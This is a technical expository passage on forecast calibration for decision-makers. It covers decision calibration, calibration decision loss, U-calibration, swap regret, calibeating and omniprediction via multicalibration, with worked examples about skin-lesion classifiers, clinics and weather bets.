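In the table, with $K=2$, four divisions tie for the largest gap, and each separates one group from the other three. Suppose the algorithm picks the one that separates C. The forecast for C becomes 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, which is correct. In the other groups combined, the carcinoma forecasts are too low by about 0.033 on average, and the melanoma forecasts are too high by the same amount. Correcting these errors changes the forecast for A to 0.133 for carcinoma and 0.067 for melanoma. The clinic now uses the cream on A instead of C, and its loss falls from 90 to 60. The clinic still expects a loss of about 77, so the algorithm needs to make further corrections.

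The process has to end because every round makes the forecasts more accurate. Adding a region's average error to its forecasts lowers their average squared error by the squared size of the correction. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the number of large corrections is limited. Zhao and colleagues show that the number of rounds is at most a constant multiple of $K/\varepsilon^2$. Apart from sampling error, a company can therefore get decision calibration without giving up accuracy.

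The search in the first step is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues replace the sharp boundaries with soft ones, so that a forecast near a boundary belongs partly to each region, and then search by gradient descent. A model that passes the soft version of the test also passes the original, but gradient descent may miss the worst division. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) notes that measuring decision calibration is computationally intractable when there are many classes, even if users have only two actions. The company can collect enough data to check its forecasts for any particular user, but it may be unable to find the user they serve worst.

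### Skin lesions and ImageNet

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven categories. They trained a neural network that reached about 90% accuracy, used about 15% of the data to recalibrate it and tested it on another 10%. To represent unknown users, they generated 500 random loss functions, with three actions in the main experiment. They compared their method with temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all forecasts more or less confident, and with Dirichlet calibration, which fits a more flexible transformation. All the methods worked better after temperature scaling, so the researchers always applied it first.

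Recalibration reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss across the 500 users, and it left smaller gaps than Dirichlet calibration did. About five rounds were enough. In one example with a more realistic loss, a hospital choosing whether to treat usually lost much more than it expected before recalibration, and almost exactly what it expected afterwards. But the users' actual losses fell only slightly. Accuracy rose by about 0.4% and squared error fell by 0.010. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that recalibration helps users predict their losses than that it reduces those losses.

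Zhao and colleagues recalibrated existing image classifiers on 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, and tested them on 10,000. They varied the number of classes from 10 to 1,000. The algorithm still reduced the gap with 1,000 classes, but by less, and it needed more rounds and overfit more easily. Dirichlet calibration helped with 10 classes but did very badly with 1,000.

Hegazy and colleagues got a different result for Dirichlet calibration with a newer classifier on all 1,000 classes. They check one user at a time instead of searching for the worst user. For each user, they sort the cases by expected payoff and find the interval where the total difference between expected and actual payoffs is largest. The number of samples needed does not grow with the number of classes. They applied this test to users who ask about a single class and to users who care whether the correct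 class is among the model's top few.

| Method | Largest error for these users | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.124 | 0.225 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.045 | 0.216 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.026 | 0.213 |
| Corrections for these users | 0.022 | 0.216 |

The method in the last row repeatedly corrects the forecasts where the test finds the largest error, much as Zhao and colleagues' algorithm does. It was the best method for the users it was designed for, but only slightly better than Dirichlet calibration, which had the best Brier score. Hegazy and colleagues also drew 1,500 users at random from each of two broader families. Vector scaling, which adjusts each class separately, was the best method for users who care about the rank of the correct class, but the worst of the recalibration methods for users with a fixed payoff for each outcome. A company therefore still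 has to decide which users to test for.

A good result for one user can also hide errors that cancel. Futami and colleagues study classes that form a tree, which might first separate harmless lesions from cancers and then separate the types of cancer. If errors at the first split raise the user's payoff 0.1 above what they expected, and errors at the second lower it by 0.1, the total matches the expectation, but developers cannot see which part of the model to fix. Futami and colleagues therefore measure the contribution of each split separately.

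### Calibration decision loss

For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much poor calibration could cost a user. Suppose that, after seeing many forecasts and outcomes, someone replaces each forecast value $p$ with $\sigma(p)$, the actual frequency of the event among cases with that forecast. No other remapping of the forecasts would help a user more. The calibration decision loss (CDL) is the largest average gain from this replacement for any user:

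$$\text{CDL}=\sup_S\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[S(p_t,y_t)-S(\sigma(p_t),y_t)\big],$$

where $T$ is the number of cases and $S$ ranges over all proper scores between 0 and 1. Since users and proper scores are equivalent, this covers users with any number of actions.

Expected calibration error (ECE), computed here without bins, is the average absolute difference between $p_t$ and $\sigma(p_t)$. Hu and Wu give an example in which a forecaster predicts rain with probability 0.4 on half of all days and 0.6 on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and 80% of the 0.6 days. The ECE is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 0.5 loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not change any of their choices.

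Other users of the same forecasts do lose. Suppose that each day someone can either bet on rain or dry weather, winning 1 if they are right and nothing otherwise, or take a guaranteed payment of 0.61. According to the forecasts, the better bet wins 60% of the time, so they take the payment. The better bet actually wins 80% of the time, so they lose 0.19 per day. With a payment just above 0.60 they would lose almost 0.20, and no user can lose more, so the CDL here is 0.2 as well.

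ECE can be much larger than CDL when small errors are spread over many forecast values. Suppose one forecaster always gives a probability of 0.99 to an event that always happens. A user with a threshold just above 0.99 never acts, and loses about 0.01 every time. Another forecaster uses 100 values equally often, from 0.01 to 1.00, and each is 0.01 too high. A user with a fixed threshold makes mistakes only at the value next to it, which comes up 1% of the time. Both forecasters have an ECE of 0.01, but by Hu and Wu's calculation the second has a CDL of at most 0.0008 over 10,000 forecasts.

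In general, Hu and Wu show that

$$\text{ECE}^2\le\text{CDL}\le2\,\text{ECE}.$$

The lower limit comes from the user whose loss is the Brier score, since that user's gain equals the average squared calibration error. A low ECE is therefore enough to protect every user, but it can be stricter than necessary, and in sequential forecasting the CDL can fall faster than the ECE.

### Which remappings a company can check

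A company usually cannot estimate the CDL from past cases. Suppose its model gives 1,000 patients 1,000 different forecasts. The observed frequency for each forecast is either 0 or 1, so a remapping that replaced each forecast with that patient's outcome would look perfect however good the original forecasts were. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) examines which restrictions on the remappings solve this problem while still allowing every proper score.

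The number of samples a test needs depends on $d$, the largest number of forecasts that the allowed remappings can split in every possible way into those above a threshold and those below it. This is called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples are enough to test the restricted CDL to within $\varepsilon$, and any test needs at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt d$ samples.

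Gopalan and colleagues prove that the task remains impossible with any finite sample even if only smooth remappings are allowed, meaning those that never move two forecasts further apart than they already were. A smooth remapping can vary slightly around 0.5, putting any chosen forecasts just above it and the others just below. However small these variations are, a user with a threshold of 0.5 will act differently on the two groups. The task becomes feasible again if the users' losses also change gradually with the forecast.

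Monotone remappings, which never reverse the order of two forecasts, work for all users. Thresholding such a remapping splits the forecasts at a single cut-off, so $d=1$. The result extends to remappings that go up and down, as long as the number of separate intervals in which they exceed any given level is limited.

A company can also repair its forecasts for all users at once if it only needs a monotone remapping. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm (1955) averages observed frequencies that are in the wrong order, as Henzi and colleagues' method did for the ice-cream stall. If equal numbers of patients have forecasts of 0.2 and 0.3, but 30% of the first group and 20% of the second are sick, both forecasts become 0.25. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the resulting forecasts do nearly as well on every bounded proper score as the best monotone remapping for that score,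 even though different users might have asked for different remappings. The algorithm cannot correct the order if the model ranks patients wrongly.

### Losses that are not linear in the outcome

When a model forecasts a probability for each class, every expected loss is a weighted sum of those probabilities. This is no longer true when a model forecasts only the average of a quantity, such as ice-cream sales. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such outcomes, which also matter for risk-averse users. The standard approach is to forecast enough additional features of the outcome that every expected loss is again a weighted sum of the forecasts. For a stall that might sell up to 100 tubs, these features could be the expected missed sales at each possible order size, which would mean about 100 features.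 Some families of losses need infinitely many.

Tang and colleagues prove that, with $m$ features, any test that reliably distinguishes decision-calibrated forecasts from those with an error above a fixed tolerance needs at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ samples, even if users have only two actions. This is because a user's action changes suddenly at a boundary.

Their remedy is to assume a smoother response. Users choose action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta L_a}$, where $L_a$ is its expected loss, instead of always taking the action with the lowest expected loss. Economists call this quantal response and use it to describe people who sometimes make mistakes, especially when two options are close. If two actions have expected losses of 0.30 and 0.35, a user with $\beta=10$ picks the better one 62% of the time, and a user with $\beta=100$ picks it 99% of the time.

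Under this assumption, the number of samples needed depends on the number of actions and the tolerance, but not on $m$. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that corrects any model without increasing its squared error. Compared with following another user's rule, a user's regret is then at most

$$2\varepsilon+\frac{\log K+1}{\beta},$$

where $K$ is the number of actions and losses lie between 0 and 1. For two actions, the second term is 0.17 at $\beta=10$ and 0.017 at $\beta=100$. The assumption may suit a doctor choosing between similar treatments, but software that always picks the lowest expected loss would not satisfy it.

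### Average guarantees and uninformative forecasts

Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration holds only on average, so Zhao and colleagues describe it as a guarantee from the company to the hospital, which the hospital cannot pass on to each patient. The guarantee also covers only decision rules that use the forecast alone. A clinic that knows its patients' ages might find that the forecasts are wrong for older people and make better decisions by adjusting for this. To rule out such improvements, the forecasts must meet stronger conditions such as multicalibration.

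Decision-calibrated forecasts can also be as uninformative as a base rate. In the cream example, the company could forecast the overall frequencies of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for all 400 patients. The clinic would then never use the cream, and would correctly expect to lose 80. That is better than the 90 it lost by trusting the original forecasts, but if it knew the actual frequencies in each group, it would use the cream on groups A and D and lose only 50.

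Zhao and colleagues avoid this outcome by starting from an informative model and correcting it without raising its squared error. But their corrections depend only on the original forecast, so two patients who started with the same forecast still share one after recalibration. If the model has missed a difference between them, the company has to improve the model itself.

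## Promise every user low regret over a sequence of forecasts

A company that recalibrates its lesion model on last year's patients assumes that next year's patients will be similar. Researchers in online learning drop this assumption. In their setting, a forecaster gives a probability in each round and then learns the outcome. An imaginary adversary chooses the outcomes and may know the forecaster's method, but not the random numbers it will draw. A guarantee that holds against this adversary also holds for real weather or markets, whether or not they follow a stable pattern. Since the forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecasts, the aim is to protect the user whom the forecasts serve worst.

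### A good Brier score can hide a badly served user

In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens in half of all rounds. One forecaster always predicts 0 or 1, and is right in 80% of the rounds with the event and 80% of those without it. Its Brier score is 0.20 per round, which is better than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting the base rate of 0.5.

Another user might have to bet on or against the event in every round. A bet on the event wins 0.9 if it happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet against it wins 0.1 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. Betting on the event is better when its probability exceeds 0.1, so this is a threshold user with $c=0.1$, except that the gaps between the two bets' payoffs are twice as large as in the standard form.

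| Per round | Bets on the event | Bets against it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the forecasts | $0.4\times0.9-0.1\times0.1=0.35$ | $0.4\times0.1-0.1\times0.9=-0.05$ | 0.30 |
| Following the base rate | $0.5\times0.9-0.5\times0.1=0.40$ | none | 0.40 |

The user would earn more by ignoring the forecaster with the better Brier score. When this forecaster predicts 0, the event still happens 20% of the time, so the user, who should bet whenever the probability is above 10%, misses a good bet. In the standard units, a threshold user with $c\le0.5$ loses 0.1 per round by following the forecasts and $0.5c$ by following the base rate. Following the forecasts therefore harms users with thresholds below 0.2 and, by symmetry, above 0.8, but benefits everyone in between.

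Choosing a different score would not solve the problem. For any bounded proper score, Kleinberg and colleagues construct a forecaster who matches the base rate on that score and a user who loses by following the forecasts.

Calibration protects every user, but it is stricter than users need. Suppose an event occurs in exactly half of 1,000 rounds, and someone forecasts 0.5 every time, then nudges each forecast by a different tiny amount towards the outcome that will occur. No user is worse off, because every proper score stays the same or improves. But each forecast value now appears only once and is off by almost 0.5, so the total miscalibration (the gap between the predicted and actual number of events, summed over all forecast values) rises from 0 to nearly 500.

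### U-calibration and V-shaped scores

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measure the regret of the worst-served user directly. Their U-calibration error is

$$\text{UCal}=\sup_S\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[S(p_t,y_t)-S(\beta,y_t)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the base rate over all $T$ rounds and $S$ ranges over all proper scores with values between −1 and 1. The base rate is the best constant forecast in hindsight for every proper score, so this is regret against the best constant forecast.

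A search over all proper scores sounds hopeless, but for yes-or-no events a much smaller family is almost enough. For any proper score, let $G(p)$ be the expected score of a truthful forecast of $p$. A V-shaped score has $G(p)=-|p-v|$, which has a single corner at $v$. It belongs to the user with threshold $v$, whose curve is

$$\min\{(1-p)v,\;p(1-v)\}=\tfrac12\big(p+v-2pv-|p-v|\big).$$

The terms without the absolute value form a straight line in $p$. Adding a straight line to $G$ changes the score by an amount that depends only on the outcome, so the change cancels out of the regret. A V-shaped score therefore has exactly twice the threshold user's regret.

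By Schervish's theorem, every proper score is a weighted sum of threshold users' losses. Its regret is therefore a weighted sum of regrets under V-shaped scores, and we only need to bound the total weight. The slope of $G$ at $p$ is $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$, which lies between −2 and 2, so it can fall by at most 4 between $p=0$ and $p=1$. Each V-shaped curve accounts for a fall of 2 per unit of weight, so the weights add up to at most 2. So no user's regret is more than twice the largest regret under a V-shaped score.

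The 80% forecaster's regret under V-shaped scores approaches 0.2 per round as the threshold approaches 0 or 1, so its U-calibration error over 1,000 rounds is between 200 and 400.

### One random forecast for every threshold

If a forecaster knew the user, a standard method called Hedge would keep that user's regret low. Hedge tracks what each action would have earned so far and picks an action at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\eta\times\text{earnings}}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly past earnings affect the choice. The expected regret of a user with two actions then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, whatever the sequence of outcomes.

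Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm, ForecastHedge, does this for all threshold users at once. Suppose that $n$ rounds have passed and the event happened in a share $\bar y$ of them. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, Hedge would tell the user with threshold $v$ to bet against the event with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\eta n(v-\bar y)}}.$$

This expression rises with $v$, so it can serve as the cumulative distribution of a random forecast. ForecastHedge draws $p_t$ so that the probability of $p_t\le v$ equals this expression for every $v$ below 1. A user who bets on the event when the forecast exceeds their threshold then makes each choice with the same probability as if they had run Hedge themselves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the expected value of the largest regret among all users is of order $\sqrt T$.

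Suppose there will be 10,000 rounds and the event happened in 750 of the first 2,500. The next forecast is centred on 0.3 and has about an 85% chance of falling between 0.25 and 0.35.

The randomness is essential because an adversary that could work out each forecast in advance could make the event happen whenever the forecast was 0.5 or less, and prevent it otherwise. A user with a threshold of 0.5 would then be wrong in every round and lose 0.5 each time, while the better of always acting and never acting would lose at most 0.25 per round on average.

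Over 10,000 rounds, a regret of order $\sqrt T$ is about 100 in total, or 0.01 per round, ignoring constants. This guarantee is useful to a surgical hospital with a threshold of 0.5. Like the guarantee from a good Brier score, it is weakest for users with very low thresholds, who lose little by always acting. ForecastHedge also needs each outcome before it makes the next forecast, so it can't be used for diseases that doctors confirm only years later.

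### Full calibration is harder

Full calibration against the same adversary takes longer to achieve. The classical method restricts forecasts to a grid of $m$ values. According to *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (2026), the errors at these values add up to about $\sqrt{mT}$, and the coarseness of the grid adds about $T/m$. The best compromise is $m\approx T^{1/3}$, which gives a total miscalibration of order $T^{2/3}$, a rate Foster and Vohra reached in 1998.

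Even fair coin flips force a miscalibration of order $\sqrt T$, because the number of heads typically differs from $T/2$ by about that much. Qiao and Valiant (2020), in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping*, proved that an adversary can force a higher order than $\sqrt T$, so full calibration can never match ForecastHedge's rate. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024) raised the lower bound slightly and proved that some exponent below $2/3$ is possible, but did not give its value. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, gave the first explicit exponent below $2/3$.

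| Bound on total miscalibration | Rate | After a million rounds, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from coin flips | $T^{0.5}$ | 1,000 |
| Lower bound of 2020 | $T^{0.528}$ | 1,470 |
| Lower bound of 2024 | $T^{0.544}$ | 1,830 |
| Upper bound of October 2026 | $T^{0.663}$ | 9,500 |
| Upper bound of 1998 | $T^{0.667}$ | 10,000 |

The recent proofs use a game played on a row of cells. One player points to an empty cell, and the other writes a plus or a minus in it. The second player may also erase minuses to the left of that cell and pluses to its right, and tries to leave as few signs as possible. The remaining signs correspond to forecast values whose errors the forecaster has not yet corrected. Dai and Fishelson found a better strategy for the second player, but their proof does not provide a practical algorithm. *Efficient Sequential Calibration* gives a reasonably fast algorithm,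 with an unspecified exponent below $2/3$.

Smooth calibration is a less strict measure that hardly changes when forecasts move by tiny amounts. Its error over $T$ forecasts can be kept to order $\sqrt T$, and *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proves that this rate is the best possible. However, Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, point out that its guarantees apply only to users whose actions change gradually with the forecast.

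### Users who may remap each forecast

A forecaster can have low U-calibration error and still make obvious mistakes. Suppose an event happens in each of the first 50 rounds and in none of the next 50. A forecaster starts with 1 and then gives the share of past rounds in which the event happened. The forecast stays at 1 until the change, then falls slowly to about 0.5. A user whose loss is the Brier score loses 25.4 in total by following these forecasts and would lose 25 by using the base rate of 0.5 in every round, so their regret is only 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in long sequences of this kind, every user's regret per round approaches zero. But if this user had treated every forecast below 1 as a 0, they would have lost only about 1.

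Swap regret is how much more a user lost than they would have under the best fixed rule for replacing each of their actions with another. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commuter who looks back at all the days on which they took route A. If their swap regret is low, they would not wish they had taken route B on those days instead.

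Kleinberg and colleagues think this matters most when someone with an interest in the user's actions controls the outcome, as in a game, where an opponent can exploit a player who has low regret only against constant actions. They see no obvious benefit from the stronger guarantee in weather forecasting, where there is no such opponent. But the example above suggests one, because a user can miss a simple correction even when nobody is trying to exploit them.

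Keeping swap regret low for every user again requires calibration. The calibration decision loss is the largest swap regret per round of any user, and it is at least the square of the expected calibration error. So if every user's total swap regret grows more slowly than $T$, the total miscalibration does too.

The known lower bounds on calibration error do not rule out a swap regret of order $\sqrt T$, because an expected calibration error of $\epsilon$ guarantees only that some user has a swap regret of at least $\epsilon^2$ per round. For example, an error of 0.1 guarantees only a swap regret of at least 0.01 per round. A swap regret of order $\sqrt T$ therefore implies only that total miscalibration is at most of order $T^{3/4}$, which is well above those lower bounds.

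Roth and Shi bound every user's swap regret without knowing the users' loss functions. For a yes-or-no event, the forecasts that lead a user to a given action always form an interval. As with decision calibration, the user has no swap regret if the forecasts in each of these intervals are right on average. The forecaster doesn't know where any user's intervals begin and end, so it tries to be right on average in every possible interval. A grid of forecasts with spacing $1/\sqrt T$ has only about $T$ intervals, and an existing algorithm keeps the total error in each of them to order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. A user with $k$ actions therefore has swap regret of order $k\sqrt{T\log T}$ at most.

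Hu and Wu removed the factor $k$ and bounded every user's swap regret at order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors. A forecaster predicting a sequence of yes-or-no events can therefore offer every user the stronger promise at nearly the same rate as the weaker one.

### More than two outcomes

With three or more outcomes, protecting threshold users is no longer enough. A user who follows forecasts calibrated for each outcome separately can do worse than one who uses the base rates, as could the clinic that had to weigh one cancer against another. Kleinberg and colleagues give another example.

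Their algorithm for $K$ outcomes counts how often each outcome has occurred, adds a random whole number between 0 and $\sqrt T$ to each count, and forecasts the resulting shares. Suppose that after 1,000 of $T = 10{,}000$ days, 500 were sunny, 300 cloudy and 200 rainy. If the random numbers are 40, 90 and 10, the forecast is 540, 390 and 210 out of 1,140, or about 0.47, 0.34 and 0.18. Every user's expected regret is at most of order $K\sqrt T$. According to Rivkin and colleagues, later researchers improved this to $\sqrt{KT}$, which is optimal. This promise is weaker than the one for yes-or-no events because it limits each user's expected regret separately, so some user might still do badly in any one run.

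Swap regret is harder to control because the forecasts that lead to an action now form a many-sided region instead of an interval. Roth and Shi show that, even for yes-or-no events, protecting a finite set of typical loss functions can fail to protect users with similar ones. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 0.49 and 0.51, and the event happens after every 0.49 and never after 0.51. A user who acts when the forecast is above 0.48 always acts and has no regret, but a user with a threshold of 0.5 is wrong every time.

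Roth and Shi avoid such sudden changes by assuming that users follow quantal response. For these users, they prove a regret rate of $T^{2/3}$ for any number of outcomes, if the forecaster knows the largest number of actions any user has.

Rivkin and colleagues drop the assumption about behaviour. With three outcomes, a user with $k$ actions divides the triangle of possible forecasts into polygons, which can be cut into smaller triangles whose number is proportional to $k$. A forecaster who is right on average in every possible triangle therefore guarantees every user swap regret of order $\sqrt{kT}$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches what a user could achieve with an algorithm designed for their own losses. For more outcomes, they again get a rate close to $\sqrt T$ when $k$ is known, but their algorithm has to check exponentially many ways of dividing up the forecasts. They also show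 that removing the dependence on $k$ would imply a breakthrough in calibration for many outcomes, so the dependence is probably unavoidable.

### A constant forecast is a weak rival

ForecastHedge uses only past outcomes. Applied to skin lesions, it would ignore the images and give every patient roughly the disease rate so far, with some added noise. Such forecasts would be of little use to a hospital that already knows the base rate. The guarantee would still hold, because it only ensures that no user does much worse than with a constant forecast.

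Switching to swap regret doesn't answer this objection. In the sequence of 50 rounds with an event and 50 without, forecasting 0.5 throughout would give no swap regret, because remapping 0.5 only produces another constant forecast, and no constant does better. The user with the Brier loss would have a total loss of 25. Forecasting the previous outcome each round, again starting with 1, would reduce this to 1.

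Foster and Hart replace the constant forecast with a more demanding benchmark, an existing forecaster who may have expertise. They start from the decomposition of the Brier score into calibration and refinement. For the 80% forecaster, the score of 0.20 is 0.04 for poor calibration plus 0.16 for refinement. A new forecaster "calibeats" this one by scoring 0.16 or less, which removes the calibration error while keeping the old forecaster's ability to sort the rounds.

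A simple method is enough. Whenever the old forecaster predicts 0, the new one predicts the fraction of earlier 0 predictions that were followed by the event, and it does the same for 1. If the old forecaster's mistakes are spread evenly over time, these fractions settle near 0.2 and 0.8. The user with a threshold of 0.1 then bets on the event in nearly every round and no longer loses by following the forecasts. The guarantee on the Brier score holds in the long run for any order of outcomes.

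This guarantee doesn't extend to every user, however. Foster and Hart prove that good calibration under the Brier score carries over to all bounded proper scores, but that calibeating does not, even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. For example, the model with laboratory test U calibeats the model with test V, since both are calibrated and U has the better Brier score, but the cream hospital still loses less with V.

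Foster and Hart's remedy is complete calibeating, which requires the new forecasts to be calibrated within every combination of old and new forecast. The model with U fails this requirement, because some patients it assigns a risk of 0.2 are certainly healthy according to V. The model that uses both tests meets it. Foster and Hart prove that complete calibeating works for all bounded proper scores at once. This means that no user can make better decisions by remapping the new forecasts or by also looking at the old ones.

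The method also works with several rival forecasters, but each added rival multiplies the number of forecast combinations. Three rivals with ten possible forecast values each produce 1,000 combinations, which the new forecasts divide further, and many of these may contain too few rounds to estimate a frequency. Online omniprediction instead compares the forecasts with a benchmark class of models that use information about each case.

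## Compete with the best model for every loss

The goal of omniprediction lies between beating a constant forecast, which is easy, and learning the true probabilities, which is usually impossible with a realistic amount of data. Developers choose a benchmark class of simpler rules, such as all linear models or all small decision trees. They then look for one predictor that serves every user nearly as well as the best rule in the class for that user's loss. Gopalan and colleagues introduced this goal in *Omnipredictors*.

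Let $\mathcal L$ be a family of loss functions and $\mathcal H$ a benchmark class, whose rules $h$ turn the information $x$ about a case directly into an action. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor for $\mathcal L$ and $\mathcal H$, with error $\delta$, if every loss $\ell$ in $\mathcal L$ has a conversion $k_\ell$ from forecasts to actions such that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\;\le\;\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\mathbb{E}\,\ell(h(x),y)+\delta.$$

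The conversion depends on the loss but not on any data, so users can apply it without retraining the model. In practice, it chooses the action that minimizes expected loss under the forecast. The left-hand side uses the same predictor for every loss, even though the rule on the right-hand side can change with the loss.

Suppose the benchmark class contains every rule that uses only one of the two laboratory tests from the earlier example. The cream hospital's best rule uses test V and loses 0.05 per patient, while the surgical hospital's best rule uses test U and loses 0.15. With the predictor that uses both tests and forecasts 0, 0.222 or 0.667, the cream hospital still loses 0.05 and the surgical hospital loses 0.125, so each does at least as well as with its best benchmark rule.

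An omnipredictor often has to come from outside the benchmark class. When the true probability is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, no single linear model has the right boundary for two different thresholds, so an omnipredictor for the class of linear models can't itself be linear.

### Multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues build omnipredictors with multicalibration, which researchers in algorithmic fairness introduced in 2018 to make forecasts reliable within many overlapping groups of people. Suppose a predictor sorts patients into cells and forecasts each cell's disease rate. Within a cell, the covariance between a rule and the outcome is

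$$\mathrm{Cov}[h(x),y]=\mathbb{E}[h(x)\,y]-\mathbb{E}[h(x)]\,\mathbb{E}[y].$$

The predictor is multicalibrated with error $\alpha$ if, for every rule in the benchmark class, the absolute covariance averages at most $\alpha$ over the cells, weighted by their size. For a yes-or-no rule, zero covariance means that the patients the rule selects in a cell have the same disease rate as the rest of that cell. If the covariance is zero for every benchmark rule, none of the rules helps distinguish sick patients from healthy ones with the same forecast.

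The model with test U is calibrated but not multicalibrated. V clears 10% of the patients in each cell, none of whom are sick. Let $h(x)=1$ for the patients V clears. The covariance is $0-0.1\times0.2=-0.02$ among patients with a forecast of 0.2, and $0-0.1\times0.6=-0.06$ among those with a forecast of 0.6. The average absolute covariance is 0.04.

The algorithm for finding and correcting such violations has four steps:

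1. Put all patients in one cell and forecast the base rate.
2. In each cell that is not too small, search for a rule whose covariance with the outcome exceeds a tolerance. If there is none in any cell, stop.
3. Otherwise, use the rule to split the cell in two, and give each part its own disease rate as its forecast.
4. If there are now too many cells, merge those with nearly equal forecasts. Return to the second step.

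In the example, every patient starts with a forecast of 0.4. Being in U's high-risk half has a covariance of $0.5\times0.6-0.5\times0.4=0.1$ with the disease, so the algorithm splits the patients on U. It then splits both halves on V, which gives forecasts of 0, 0.222, 0 and 0.667. Merging the two cells with a forecast of 0 gives the predictor described above.

Splitting a cell with a yes-or-no rule $h$ lowers the squared error there by $\mathrm{Cov}[h,y]^2/\mathrm{Var}[h]$. The first split lowers the Brier score by $0.1^2/0.25=0.04$, from 0.24 to 0.20, and the splits on V lower it to 0.178. Merging similar cells raises the score only slightly, so the process has to end, for the same reason that recalibration for decisions does.

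The search in the second step only needs a weak agnostic learner, a procedure that finds some rule with a useful covariance whenever the benchmark class contains one with a larger covariance. The rule it finds doesn't have to be the best one.

### Why multicalibration works for convex losses

A loss is convex if the average of two actions never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. A threshold user's loss is convex if the action $t$ is the probability of treating the patient, because the loss is then $ct$ for a healthy patient and $(1-c)(1-t)$ for a sick one, and both are linear in $t$.

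To see why a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for such losses, take a cell with forecast $p$ and any benchmark rule $h$:

1. Replace the rule's actions for the sick patients in the cell by their average, and do the same for the healthy patients. Because the loss is convex, this cannot raise the rule's average loss.
2. Multicalibration makes these two averages nearly equal, so replace both with the rule's average action in the whole cell. If the loss changes by at most $B$ for each unit of change in the action, this raises the average loss over all cells by at most $2\alpha B$.
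3. The modified rule now takes one action for everyone in the cell. Since $p$ is the cell's disease rate, no single action has a lower average loss than the best response to $p$.

So the user's loss from following the forecasts is at most $2\alpha B$ higher than the loss from the original rule. The argument relies only on $B$ and the convexity of the loss, so it covers all such losses at once.

The second step fails for the model with U. Among patients with a forecast of 0.2, treating everyone V doesn't clear means treating all of the sick but only 87.5% of the healthy. Taking the same action for all of these patients would lose this advantage.

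The result also covers weighted sums of benchmark rules, because the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. Checking the covariance with each of two features is therefore enough to compete with linear combinations of them. The error grows in proportion to the total weight.

However, the worst-case number of cells is very large. A gap of 0.02 for threshold users requires $\alpha=0.01$, and Gopalan and colleagues' upper limit is then 192 million cells, even with a perfect search for violations. The actual number can be far smaller (the example above needed three), but a company can't be sure from the theorem alone that a usable predictor exists for its problem.

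### Where the link fails

Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which multicalibration is not enough. Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, and the event happens if the number of heads is even. No single coin gives any information about the event, so every weighted sum of the coins has zero covariance with the event. A constant forecast of 0.5 is therefore perfectly multicalibrated against these sums.

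But the rule "act if there are at least two heads" is correct whenever there are one or two heads, which is three quarters of the time. A user with a threshold of 0.5 loses 0.25 per toss by following the forecast but only 0.125 by following this rule. The theorem doesn't cover the rule, because applying a cut-off to a weighted sum gives something that isn't a weighted sum. Moving the cut-off into the loss function makes the loss non-convex, so the theorem still doesn't apply.

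This limitation matters in practice because hospitals and banks usually act when a score exceeds a cut-off. To compete with such rules, developers have to include them in the benchmark class and search them for violations. In the coin example, the cut-off rule has a covariance of 0.125 with the event, so the algorithm would find it and split the cases into cells with event frequencies of 0.75 and 0.25.

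### Comparing real and simulated outcomes

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct route that does not need convexity. As in the definition of decision calibration, let $\hat y$ be an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. If these were the real outcomes, the forecasts would be the true probabilities, and best-responding to them would be at least as good as any other rule for any loss. The predictor is an omnipredictor if this comparison also holds, approximately, for the real outcomes:

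$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),y)\approx\mathbb{E}\,\ell(k_\ell(p(x)),\hat y)\le\mathbb{E}\,\ell(h(x),\hat y)\approx\mathbb{E}\,\ell(h(x),y).$$

The inequality in the middle always holds. Calibration guarantees the approximation on the left, which means that users who follow the forecasts estimate their own loss correctly. The approximation on the right means that they also estimate the loss of every benchmark rule correctly. If both approximations are accurate to within $\varepsilon$, the predictor's error is at most $2\varepsilon$. A predictor has loss outcome indistinguishability if the difference between a benchmark rule's loss and the user's own is about the same for real and simulated outcomes.

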